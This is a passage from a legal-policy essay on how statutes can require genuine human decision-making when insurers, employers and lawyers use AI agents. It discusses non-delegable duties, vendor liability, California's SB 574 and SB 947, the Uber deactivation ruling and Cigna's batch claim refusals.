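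The UK Supreme Court applied the doctrine to schools in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), after a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury in a swimming lesson run by contractors. Lord Sumption limited it to cases with several features, including a vulnerable or dependent claimant who has no control over how the defendant performs the duty. A sick patient has little control over an insurer's review process, but is not in the insurer's care the way a pupil is in a school's. Leaving that argument to a court would be unwise when the statute can impose the duty expressly.

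Despite its name, a non-delegable duty doesn't forbid delegation. The motorist could use a mechanic and the school could use a swimming contractor, but neither could hand over the liability. A non-delegation clause, by contrast, makes it a breach to hand over the reserved act at all.

The difference shows when a contractor's software refuses a claim and the refusal is medically correct. The insurer has broken a non-delegation clause. If it had only a non-delegable duty to review claims carefully, it has done nothing wrong, and it could replace every physician with software and pay compensation for the mistakes. The duty therefore has to include the human:

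> The insurer must ensure that a reviewing physician decides every refusal, whoever does the work. If a contractor fails to comply with this section, the insurer has failed to comply. No contract can reduce this duty.

The clause refers to failure to comply rather than negligence because the traditional doctrine of negligence generally requires that somebody was careless. Software can't be negligent, and the parties could spend years arguing about which engineer was negligent.

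Federal rules for Medicare Advantage already give the insurer "ultimate responsibility" for meeting the terms of its contract with the government, whatever arrangements it makes with contractors, subcontractors and related companies. But the families suing UnitedHealth had to rely instead on its promises to members, so a drafter who wants patients to be able to enforce the duty should give them that right.

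### Testing who is in control

Holding a company liable for its contractors does not help much when the contractor is nominally in charge, as when a management company runs a doctor-owned practice. Two states passed laws on such companies in 2025, and both laws list particular powers.

Oregon's SB 951 bars a management company from having the final say on matters that include hiring and dismissing clinicians, setting their pay and schedules, deciding how long they may spend with a patient, diagnostic coding, clinical standards, prices, and contracts with insurers. The company may still advise and assist. Practices and management companies that existed before the law have until January 2029 to comply, so the hearings about ApolloMD in Eugene were an early test involving a newly formed practice. The law also exempts telemedicine providers with no physical location in Oregon, which leaves a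 large gap for AI agents because a clinic run mostly by software has little need for a building.

California's SB 351, in force since January 2026, bars private equity groups and hedge funds involved with medical or dental practices from interfering with a doctor's judgment about decisions such as which tests a patient needs, when to refer the patient or how many patients to see in a given time. They also may not control, or accept delegated power over, certain matters, including the content of medical records, coding and billing decisions, and the dismissal of doctors on grounds of clinical competence. The wording on delegated power is worth copying because it prevents doctors from voluntarily signing these decisions away.

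SB 351 is weak because its coverage depends on who the investor is. It does not cover an insurer or a software company that runs a practice in the same way, though California's older ban on the corporate practice of medicine may still apply. The Attorney General can seek an injunction under SB 351, but no reported judgment seems to have interpreted it yet.

For the insurance rule, the list can be short:

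> Only the reviewing physician may have the final say, by contract or in practice, over whether to refuse a claim, how long to spend on it or which records to see. Others may give advice and clerical help.

The clause covers software settings as well as managers. If the contractor's system closes each file after 90 seconds, whoever chose that setting has decided how long the physician can spend on it. Time limits and access rights are usually recorded in the system, so they should be easier to prove than the unwritten arrangements in Oregon.

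### Making the vendor answerable

The company that supplies the software can also be liable in its own right. In the leading American case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, but not the employers.

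Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The alleged agent in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) was therefore Workday, not its software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it. She found that rejecting applicants is such a function and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated it to Workday.

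Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Lin answered with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor were not liable either, apparently nobody would be. She also saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person, since employers could then avoid the law by buying a program. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

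In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, and Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications over the relevant period. In June 2026 she let claims under California law continue, reasoning that a vendor there is directly liable for its own part in an employer's regulated activities. In July, while the parties were still exchanging evidence, she refused Workday an immediate appeal (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). No court has decided whether the software discriminated. Evidence may be hard to get because attorney-client privilege lets Workday withhold its bias-testing data (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

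California wrote much the same theory into its employment regulations in October 2025. They define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", directly or indirectly, including through an automated decision system. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) counts the judge, the regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers as three independent drafters who reached the same position. They are hardly independent, since California finalised the regulation after Lin's order and the lawyers were pleading their case before her. Chang argues more convincingly that the theory does not depend on federal guidance about AI in hiring, which the government withdrew in January 2025, because "agent" is an old common-law term.

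Lin's indifference to whether a person or a program does the work suits discrimination law, which protects applicants from both. It is not enough for a human-only rule, which has to distinguish between them. The clause must make the vendor subject to the duty to use a human:

> Anyone who carries out any part of a decision to refuse a claim on an insurer's behalf, directly or indirectly, with people or with software, must comply with this section as if they were the insurer.

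Vendors and their customers will then bargain over who pays. Chang regards this as healthy because the law holds the company that makes the decision liable, and the contract can spread the cost. But if the vendor agrees to cover everything, the insurer has less reason to check the vendor's work. To keep both companies attentive, a drafter could forbid each from reimbursing the other's penalties.

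### Passing the duty down the chain

The contractor may itself use subcontractors, whom the insurer has never met. Article 28 of the GDPR handles this by contract. A company that processes personal data for another needs written authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor, must impose the same data protection obligations on it, and remains fully liable to its customer if the subcontractor fails. An equivalent for claims work has to deal with software as well:

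> A contractor may pass claims work to a subcontractor only with the insurer's written consent and under a contract that imposes the same duties. Anything done on a contractor's behalf by software, or by any agent that the software creates, copies or calls on, is the contractor's own act.

The second sentence is there because AI agents can create other agents. An agent with a thousand claims to process might start one agent to extract the records, another to compare them with the coverage criteria and a third to write the letters. It might also use another company's agent.

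A clause that says "the contractor may not appoint subagents" would probably not prevent a contractor's AI agent from starting another one. Agency law traditionally requires an agent to have the principal's authority to appoint a subagent, and holds the agent responsible for what the subagent does, but it assumes that the agent is a person. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a legal agent consents to act under the principal's control, owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay for exceeding its authority. Software does none of these things. When one program starts another, the contractor has used more software but has not appointed a subagent in the legal sense. An AI agent also cannot sign the contract that is supposed to pass the duty down, so the sample clause attributes the AI agent's acts to the company that runs it.

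The clause's list of verbs draws on *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which defines an AI agent to include agents created by another agent, copies of an agent, and groups of agents acting together. Blycha and colleagues also point out that the technical standards for agents can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. This matters most when a contractor's agent calls on an outside agent, because the companies behind the two agents may have no contract with each other. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties every agent to a responsible legal person. Until one exists, an insurer could require its contractors to block calls to any outside agent the insurer has not approved.

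When a duty exists only in contracts, the insurer can enforce it but the patient usually can't, and an insurer that is happy with the refusals has no reason to sue. The chain of contracts therefore works best as a supplement to the insurer's own liability.

### Work done abroad

Claims work can easily move to another state or country. American courts generally presume that a statute does not apply outside the legislature's own territory unless its wording is clear. The insurance rule should therefore depend on where the patient is insured:

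> This section applies to every refusal of a claim under a policy issued in this state, wherever anyone does the work.

The GDPR takes a similar approach and covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American state that does this mainly risks a constitutional challenge for regulating business elsewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected one such challenge in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, nearly all of which live in other states.

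Workday raised the opposite problem, arguing that California law could not cover applicants who live and apply for jobs elsewhere. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin answered that it didn't matter where the plaintiffs lived because they had alleged wrongdoing inside California, where Workday designs and runs the tools. At the hearing she had said that Workday's position would expose it to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". A state with many software companies could use the same reasoning to cover vendors who work for insurers elsewhere.

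The rule's wording cannot give a regulator the power to search an office in another country, but the insurer is licensed in the state, which is another reason to keep it liable for everyone it uses. The rule can also allow outsourcing only if the regulator may inspect the contractor's records, as the Medicare Advantage rules do.

### Spellcheckers and databases

Read literally, "any part of a decision" covers the insurer's email provider, its database and the spellchecker that corrects the refusal letter. Legislatures have mostly addressed this problem by listing tools that are excluded. California's employment regulations, for example, exclude word processors, spreadsheets, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and several similar tools from the definition of "automated-decision system", provided that they do not make a decision about an employment benefit.

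The proviso matters more than the list. Lin gave the example of an employer who sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire, but the employer has plainly discriminated. Product names are also becoming less reliable, since ordinary office software now comes with AI models that can draft a refusal letter. An exemption should therefore depend on what the software does:

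> This section does not apply to software that only stores, finds, sends or calculates information, or corrects spelling and grammar. It does apply if the software scores or ranks claims, recommends a refusal, or writes the reasons for one.

Chang would draw the line by how much weight the output carries. A database without scoring carries none, while a recommendation that recruiters can reject but almost never do carries as much as an automatic rejection. Chang also excludes the publisher of an open-source model that an employer downloads and runs itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. The same exclusion would make sense when an insurer runs such a model, as long as the insurer remains responsible for how it uses the model.

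Summaries are the hardest case. A program that condenses a 400-page medical record into one paragraph does not score or recommend anything, but if it leaves out a scan, that omission may determine the outcome of the claim. Covering summaries in the clause would bring much useful software under the rule. Exempting them is probably better, provided the rule also requires the physician to look at the original record.

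## Saying what the human must do personally

A rule that covers every contractor and vendor still has to state what the physician does with each file, and that depends mostly on the verb it uses. "Sign", "review", "supervise", "corroborate", "decide" and "perform" all require some human involvement, but they leave very different amounts of the work to the AI agent. Courts argued about several of these verbs long before AI, because ministers, agency heads and senior lawyers have always had staff to do their work for them.

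### Deciding in person

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law allowed this only after a "full hearing". The firms complained that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and had issued the order after talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear", and the Court held that the order could not stand if the firms' claim was true.

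The ruling required less than that phrase suggests. An examiner could take the evidence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary himself had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified the order. By that standard, the claims agent in the insurance example may collect and organise the patient's records, but the physician can't just adopt the agent's conclusion.

The dispute went back to the Court several times. The Secretary said he had read parts of the transcript, which ran to some 10,000 pages, read the firms' briefs at home and discussed the findings with officials. In 1938 the Court overturned the order because the firms had not had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims, but it did not object to how little of the transcript he had read.

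In 1941 the Supreme Court went further and ruled out questioning officials about how they reached a decision. The firms' lawyers had examined the Secretary at length on how he studied the record and what he left to his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because nobody may question a judge in that way and officials deserve the same respect. A 1971 case allowed exceptions when there is a strong showing of bad faith or when officials leave no findings for a court to read.

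So American officials who hold hearings have a duty to decide personally, but a breach is very hard to prove. The 1941 ruling protects government decision-makers, but a patient's lawyer can still question an insurer's physician under oath. A rule that requires a public official, such as a benefits officer, to "decide" will be hard to enforce unless it also requires an act that leaves a trace.

#### Ministers and their departments

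English law started from the opposite assumption. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a senior civil servant had requisitioned a food factory under a wartime power held by the Commissioners of Works, in practice a minister. The owners objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene answered that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so Parliament must expect officials to act for them. The official's decision is legally the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

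In a human-only rule, "supervise" roughly means choosing the staff, setting the policy and taking the blame, without looking at individual cases. This suits a government department reasonably well, because the official who did look at the case is also human. If a drafter lets a medical director "supervise" an insurer's AI claims agent, it's possible that no human has looked at the case.

*Carltona* may not extend to software, since Lord Greene relied on the officials being responsible people. Parliament apparently thought it safer to legislate. The Social Security Act 1998 allows certain benefit decisions to be made by an officer acting for the Secretary of State or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

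A statute can displace *Carltona*, as the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Adams* (2020). In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, without trial. The legislation let the Secretary of State make such an order, and separately listed three ranks of minister who could sign it. The court inferred that making the order and signing it were different acts, and that only the Secretary of State could make it. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case, so the court held that the detention was unlawful and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

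That took 47 years, partly because the legislation didn't explicitly require the Secretary of State to decide personally. California's administrative procedure code is much clearer. Under section 11500(a) of the Government Code, an agency may delegate a power given to the "agency", but not one given to the "agency itself", unless its own statute allows it to delegate the power to hear and decide. When the "agency itself" hears a contested case, a member who didn't hear the evidence may not vote.

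A drafter should copy the method of defining a term once, but use a clearer term than "itself". That word has its special meaning only because of a definition elsewhere, so a reader of a single section could easily take it for emphasis. But the definition lets one code reserve some powers and allow the rest to be delegated, without arguing about each one. An insurance code could similarly define "personally decide" once and use the phrase only where a human must make the decision.

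#### When nobody decided

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how a requirement of human thought can hurt the person it might seem to protect. An officer at the Australian Taxation Office entered some details into a template, and software produced a letter telling a taxpayer, Pintarich, that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including the interest on his debt. Pintarich paid. The office then said that it had never decided to waive the rest of the interest and that he still owed it.

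Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed, so the taxpayer had no decision to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to accept that automated systems now make decisions, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it had sent out as its own.

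The majority's definition helps against rubber-stamping, because a physician who clicks without reading has not gone through any mental process either. But an insurer could use the same argument to withdraw an automated approval letter after the patient has had the treatment. The insurance rule should therefore reserve only refusals for the physician, and make approvals bind the insurer whether or not anybody thought about them.

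### What a signature promises

The strength of "sign" depends on what the law makes the signature mean, though it looks like the weakest of the verbs. American lawyers sign the papers they file in court, and Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats the signature as certifying that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer had signed papers containing a forgery allegation that had no factual basis. The trial court ordered his law firm to pay part of a $100,000 sanction. The rule at the time provided for a sanction on "the person who signed", and the Supreme Court held that this meant the individual lawyer, not the firm. Justice Scalia reasoned that the rule was meant to impress on signers a personal responsibility they could not delegate. A signing lawyer may not rely on a trusted subordinate or partner to judge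 whether the paper is sound, because the signature also states that the signer has applied his own judgment.

This is about as strong a description of what a signature should mean as a drafter could want. It was less satisfactory as a liability rule, because a firm could set the deadlines and staffing and pay nothing when an overworked associate signed something false. Since a 1993 amendment, courts must normally hold the firm jointly responsible.

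The rule should pair the duty to use judgment, which falls on one human being, with liability, which falls on that person and on the organisation. A signature alone certifies very little, so if the insurance rule has the physician sign refusals, it should state what the signature certifies, such as that the physician read the records and personally concluded that the treatment was unnecessary.

### "Delegate" and "verify" in SB 574

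California's SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies these ideas directly to AI. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) has the final text. The central sentence is "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The next paragraph requires a lawyer who uses such AI "to assist in the practice of law" to keep confidential information out of systems that outsiders can see into, take reasonable steps to verify the output, correct its errors and tell the court about AI use in any document submitted to it.

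The Act defines "generative artificial intelligence" but neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". Fraser argues in *California SB 574* that these omissions could make the ban extremely broad. California courts have struggled to define the practice of law for a century. A 1922 case approved a definition that includes giving legal advice and preparing contracts. Later courts held that clerical help with forms is not legal practice, but that software that suggests how to complete a court filing can be, as with the bankruptcy website in *Reynoso*.

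Fraser then substitutes ordinary tasks into the sentence. If drafting advice or choosing the right form is the practice of law, a lawyer may not delegate that task to AI. The ban makes no exception for a lawyer who supervises the work, although lawyers routinely have paralegals prepare first drafts. Read this way, the ban would leave AI with little more than clerical work.

*SB 574 Advances* (2026), from the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, replies that the clause will probably do little to stop lawyers from using AI as a tool. The Act also requires lawyers to verify AI output and to disclose AI use in documents they file, and those duties would be nearly pointless if having AI draft part of a brief already broke the law. A court would therefore probably conclude that "delegate" means something more than "use".

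The difficulty is saying how much more the lawyer must do personally. The Governor of California's signing announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the law as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs and giving legal judgment. The word "fully" isn't in the statute. If it were, a lawyer who had an AI agent write a brief and then changed the heading could claim not to have fully handed over the work. The governor's reading bans very little, while Fraser's bans much of what lawyers already do.

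A drafter can make the requirement clear by naming the act the human must do personally. "The practice of law" covers a whole profession, so no one can tell which part of it the lawyer must keep. "May not delegate the choice of which arguments to make" would be narrower, and both sides would understand it.

SB 574 comes closer to this in its section on arbitrators, the private judges whom the parties to a dispute appoint. An arbitrator may not "delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Earlier versions also prohibited, among other things, replacing the arbitrator's independent analysis and relinquishing decision-making powers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) noted that these prohibitions used various synonyms for "delegate", and the final text omits most of them.

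The phrase "any part" is strict. In 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes submitted entirely in writing, available if both sides agree to use it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), the system evaluates the merits, makes recommendations and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then reviews the result and revises it if necessary. Evaluating the merits is part of deciding, so the arrangement looks unlawful if the human is "the arbitrator". The association, which opposed the bill, might answer that the parties chose the AI themselves and that the arbitrator delegated nothing. The new section doesn't state that an arbitrator must be a natural person.

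#### How "read" disappeared

The part of SB 574 on legal citations began with a stronger verb. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which ChatGPT had invented 21 of the 23 quotations. The lawyer admitted that he had not checked them. The wording then changed as follows:

- The court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified".
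- The bill copied this in January 2026 and still had it in late June.
- At the start of July, the author agreed to let the filing lawyer certify that they, or an attorney under their supervision, had personally read every case.
- The enacted version forbids citations that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". "The attorney" has become "an attorney", and nobody has to read anything.

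Changing "the" to "an" is sensible, since several lawyers often share responsibility for a brief and having each of them check every case would be wasteful. Dropping "read" is harder to defend. A lawyer can verify a citation by checking a database to see that the case exists. That catches an invented case but not an invented quotation from a real one, and fake quotations were the main problem in *Noland*.

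Other parts of the Act fill some of the gap. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify any AI output, and must correct any "hallucinated" material they use. But the phrase "reasonable steps" doesn't require lawyers to do the checking themselves, so a lawyer could have a second AI agent check the quotations, which might even be more accurate than having a tired associate do it. That should be acceptable if the legislature only wanted accuracy, but it should have kept "read" if it wanted a lawyer who knows what the cases say and can answer a judge's questions about them.

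### "Solely" and "primarily" in SB 947

The governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on the same day. It applies from 1 July 2027 to employers that use an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss staff. The governor vetoed an earlier bill by the same senator, SB 7, on 13 October 2025, though some online guides treat it as the law in force. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) quotes the governor's complaint that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools.

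The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets up three levels of reliance:

- An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system when it makes a disciplinary or termination decision.
- An employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it.
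- An employer that relies on the output to a lesser extent has no duty under these provisions to involve a human.

The employer makes the decision at every level, and an employer can be a company, so the Act never requires a human to decide that somebody should lose their job.

#### How much human involvement defeats "solely"

European courts have more experience with "solely", because Article 22 of the GDPR uses the word. The SCHUFA case was about whose act counted as the decision. A case brought by Uber drivers raised the question of how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

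Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that the decisions were not automated, because employees in its risk team investigated the flags and two of them had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part amounted to much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, over automated decisions that included deductions from drivers' pay.

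The Amsterdam judges therefore read "solely" to cover a decision with only token human involvement, although a literal reading would have excluded one that involved two employees. They could draw on European regulators' guidance that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They also made Uber prove what its staff had done.

A Californian court might not follow them. Because SB 947 has a separate rule for decisions that rest "primarily" on a system, a judge could conclude that "solely" excludes any human contribution, and that a decision with some human input falls under the "primarily" rule instead. Amazon's practice in the late 2010s would be a good test. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that one of Amazon's lawyers told a federal labour agency that its productivity system generated terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied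 to press reports that supervisors could override the system. An unused power to override is not a contribution to the decision, so this should count as relying solely on the system, though an employer would probably argue otherwise.

SB 947 also has a small gap in its wording. It forbids relying solely on "an ADS" (automated decision system), so an employer whose AI agent combines the scores of two separate systems could argue that it relied solely on neither, and perhaps primarily on neither. A court should reject this argument, but the wording "solely on one or more automated systems" would have prevented it.

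#### From "assist" to "primarily"

The first version of the human check was much broader. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, promised "independent verification" whenever an employer used a system "to assist" in firing or disciplining someone.

Business groups objected. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), the California Manufacturers & Technology Association said that a manager could easily investigate one decision in a small workforce, but not the routine attendance and productivity flags of a company with thousands of workers. The association did not want staff to repeat work that the AI had already done. In April 2026 the bill's author agreed to apply the duty only where an employer "primarily relies" on the AI's output.

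The objection has some force against "assist". Under that wording, a manager who glanced at a dashboard and then spent a week investigating a complaint would have had to arrange a second investigation, because the dashboard had assisted. But the Act doesn't define "primarily", and employers now have a reason to describe the software as one factor among several. A one-line comment from a supervisor might be enough to support that description.

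The Act partly solves this problem by reversing the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This is the best feature of the drafting, because otherwise an employee would have to prove how much weight a manager gave to a score, which is nearly as hard as proving what the Secretary of Agriculture considered.

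#### From "investigate" to "corroborate"

The second change came in the final amendment, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates to 21 August. In April the bill required a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. That wording was still in the bill when the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) examined it on 10 June, and at a hearing on 23 June. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the amendment replaced it with a requirement that the employer have a human corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information that supports the decision.

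The notice to the employee changed to match. It would have stated that a reviewer had conducted an independent investigation, and now states that a human "reviewed the decision and corroborated the ADS output". The employee also lost the right to receive the corroborating information, so they are told that somebody checked the decision but not what that person looked at. The press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office on the bill's passage, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, uses "verification" without "independent". It still refers to systems that "assist", four months after the bill's author agreed to drop that trigger.

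The same amendment replaced "worker", which had included independent contractors, with "employee", and removed "deactivation" from the main duties. A driver like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam would now have to show they were an employee before the Act helped them. The drafters missed one reference to a "deactivation decision", in the clause on the burden of proof.

SB 947 almost certainly lets a reviewer corroborate an output using only the data that produced it. The bill names the system's own data as a permitted source and joins it to the alternatives with "or". The legislature also deleted the word "independent" from the bill. An employee's lawyer could still argue that corroboration means support from another source. In California criminal law, for example, other evidence must corroborate an accomplice's testimony, and the accomplice can't provide it by repeating the story.

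CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. This is prudent, but the Act only lists these as things that supporting information "may include". SmarterArticles is closer to the Act's wording when it describes the human's job as checking the machine's output "using the machine's own numbers".

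Such a check is sometimes useful, as two cases from the committees' papers show. In one, a company put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the footage would have seen the other car and caught the mistake, because the footage, though it was the system's own data, contained much more than the score.

The other case involves a Mr Diallo, who worked in a Los Angeles office. His entry pass stopped working, then his computer accounts closed, and finally two people escorted him from the building. His manager and director were baffled and could not stop it. After three weeks they found that a previous manager, who had himself been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. A reviewer who checked the dismissal against that system's data would have found an expired contract and confirmed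 the decision, whereas a phone call to Diallo's current manager would have shown that it was wrong.

Checking the input data catches mistakes in how a system read the data, but not mistakes in the data itself. If the claims agent in the insurance example works from a file that lacks a scan, a physician who checks its reasoning against the same file will agree with it. A drafter who wants "corroborate" to mean more should require the human to consult at least one relevant source that the system did not use, such as the patient's own doctor in the insurance case.

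SB 947 also lacks the word "personally", which SB 574 has. An employer has to "direct a human to corroborate" the output, but the Act allows that human to ask a second AI agent to compare it with the records and then accept the agent's answer. The Act also doesn't require the human to have any particular training or seniority. It does bar the employer from using output that the reviewer finds misleading, a rule Uber's reviewers could not rely on.

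### Choosing the verb

"Review" is probably the most common verb in recent laws and one of the least informative. It requires the human to look at something but doesn't specify what to look at or what to do about it. "Review the recommendation" is weaker than "review the patient's records" because the agent wrote the recommendation. If a drafter has to use "review", changing its object will usually help more than adding an adjective such as "meaningful", unless the rule defines the adjective.

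At the other end, a rule that a nurse must "perform" every patient assessment, as in the Illinois bill, leaves the agent no part in the assessment. That is appropriate where the value lies in human contact, or where the human will notice things that never reach a computer. Elsewhere it has serious drawbacks. If a physician had to perform every step of an insurance review, including finding the documents, patients would wait longer for approvals as well as refusals.

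"Decide" fits the insurance rule best, but the *Morgan* cases show its weakness, which is that deciding happens in the physician's head. The remedy is to add a small act that the physician must perform, and that somebody else can check:

> Only a reviewing physician may decide to refuse a claim. Before deciding, the physician must personally read the original records that bear on the refusal and form their own view of whether the treatment is necessary. The physician may use software to find and organise the records, but may not delegate the reading or the decision.

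"Personally read" restores what SB 574 lost. "Form their own view" draws on the patent rule on conception and Justice Scalia's account of a signature. The last sentence names two acts instead of a profession, which avoids the problem with "the practice of law". It also expressly permits the agent's clerical work.

The clause still lets the agent choose which records to bring to the physician's attention. An agent that picks six pages out of 400 may settle the outcome before the physician starts reading. Giving the physician the final say over which records to see limits this, but only if they have the time and inclination to look for more.

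| Wording | What an agent may still do | What the human must do | How an organisation can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sign" or "approve" | Everything up to the signature | Put their name to the result | Have the human sign in batches without reading |
| "Review" | Investigate, conclude and draft the reasons | Look at something, often only the agent's summary | Show the human a short summary that supports the result |
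| "Supervise" | Handle each case from start to finish | Oversee the system or the staff in general | Appoint one senior person over thousands of cases |
| "Not solely" automated | Nearly everything | Contribute something, and more than a token under the Amsterdam ruling | Add a human step that never changes the outcome |
| "Corroborate", as in SB 947 | Recommend the dismissal and assemble the evidence | Find support for it, possibly in the system's own data | Check the output against the same faulty data, or deny relying "primarily" on it |
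| "Personally verify", as in SB 574 | Research and draft the filing | Confirm each citation | Confirm that the case exists without reading it |
| "Not delegate" a whole profession | Anything that counts as assistance | Keep some undefined core of the work | Describe the agent's work as assistance |
| "Decide" | Gather, sort and analyse the evidence | Weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion | Adopt the agent's conclusion and say that the human agreed with it |
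| "Personally read the records and decide" | Find and organise the records | Read the originals, then reach a conclusion | Let the agent choose what the human reads |
| "Perform" | Only work outside the reserved task | Carry out the whole task | Define the task so narrowly that little remains in it |

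## What human signatures on other people's or machines' work have been worth

Whichever verb a drafter chooses, the usual proof of compliance is a signature or a click. Journalists, auditors and courts have examined what such approvals were worth in insurance, mortgage lending and litigation, and researchers have recently tested people who approve AI agents' work. The investigations show how people sign when their employer wants speed, but rarely how many of the signed items were wrong. In the experiments, researchers can count the mistakes because they planted them, but the reviewers had little at stake.

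### Cigna's batch refusals

Doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing claim refusals generated by a computer long before AI agents existed. Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks it for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, to sign. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

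In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed in batches, and one doctor put the pace at 50 refusals in ten seconds. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

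The system made it profitable to refuse small claims. An ordinary refusal, which a nurse screened and a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which officials estimated would produce 17,800 new refusals a year and save $2.4 million. The expense of a doctor's review had given patients some protection, whether or not the doctor caught any mistakes, and signing refusals in batches removed that protection.

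Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them.

The records are strong evidence that the doctors were not reading files, since nobody can read one in 1.2 seconds. They don't show how many of the refusals were wrong, and a well-made list might be right most of the time. ProPublica followed one patient, himself a doctor, after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D deficiency test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently reviewed the case individually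 and still got it wrong.

A congressional letter, which ProPublica also reported, said that about 80 percent of certain Cigna refusals to approve treatment in advance were overturned on appeal. That figure can't be applied to PxDx, because it concerns a different kind of refusal and because people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't.

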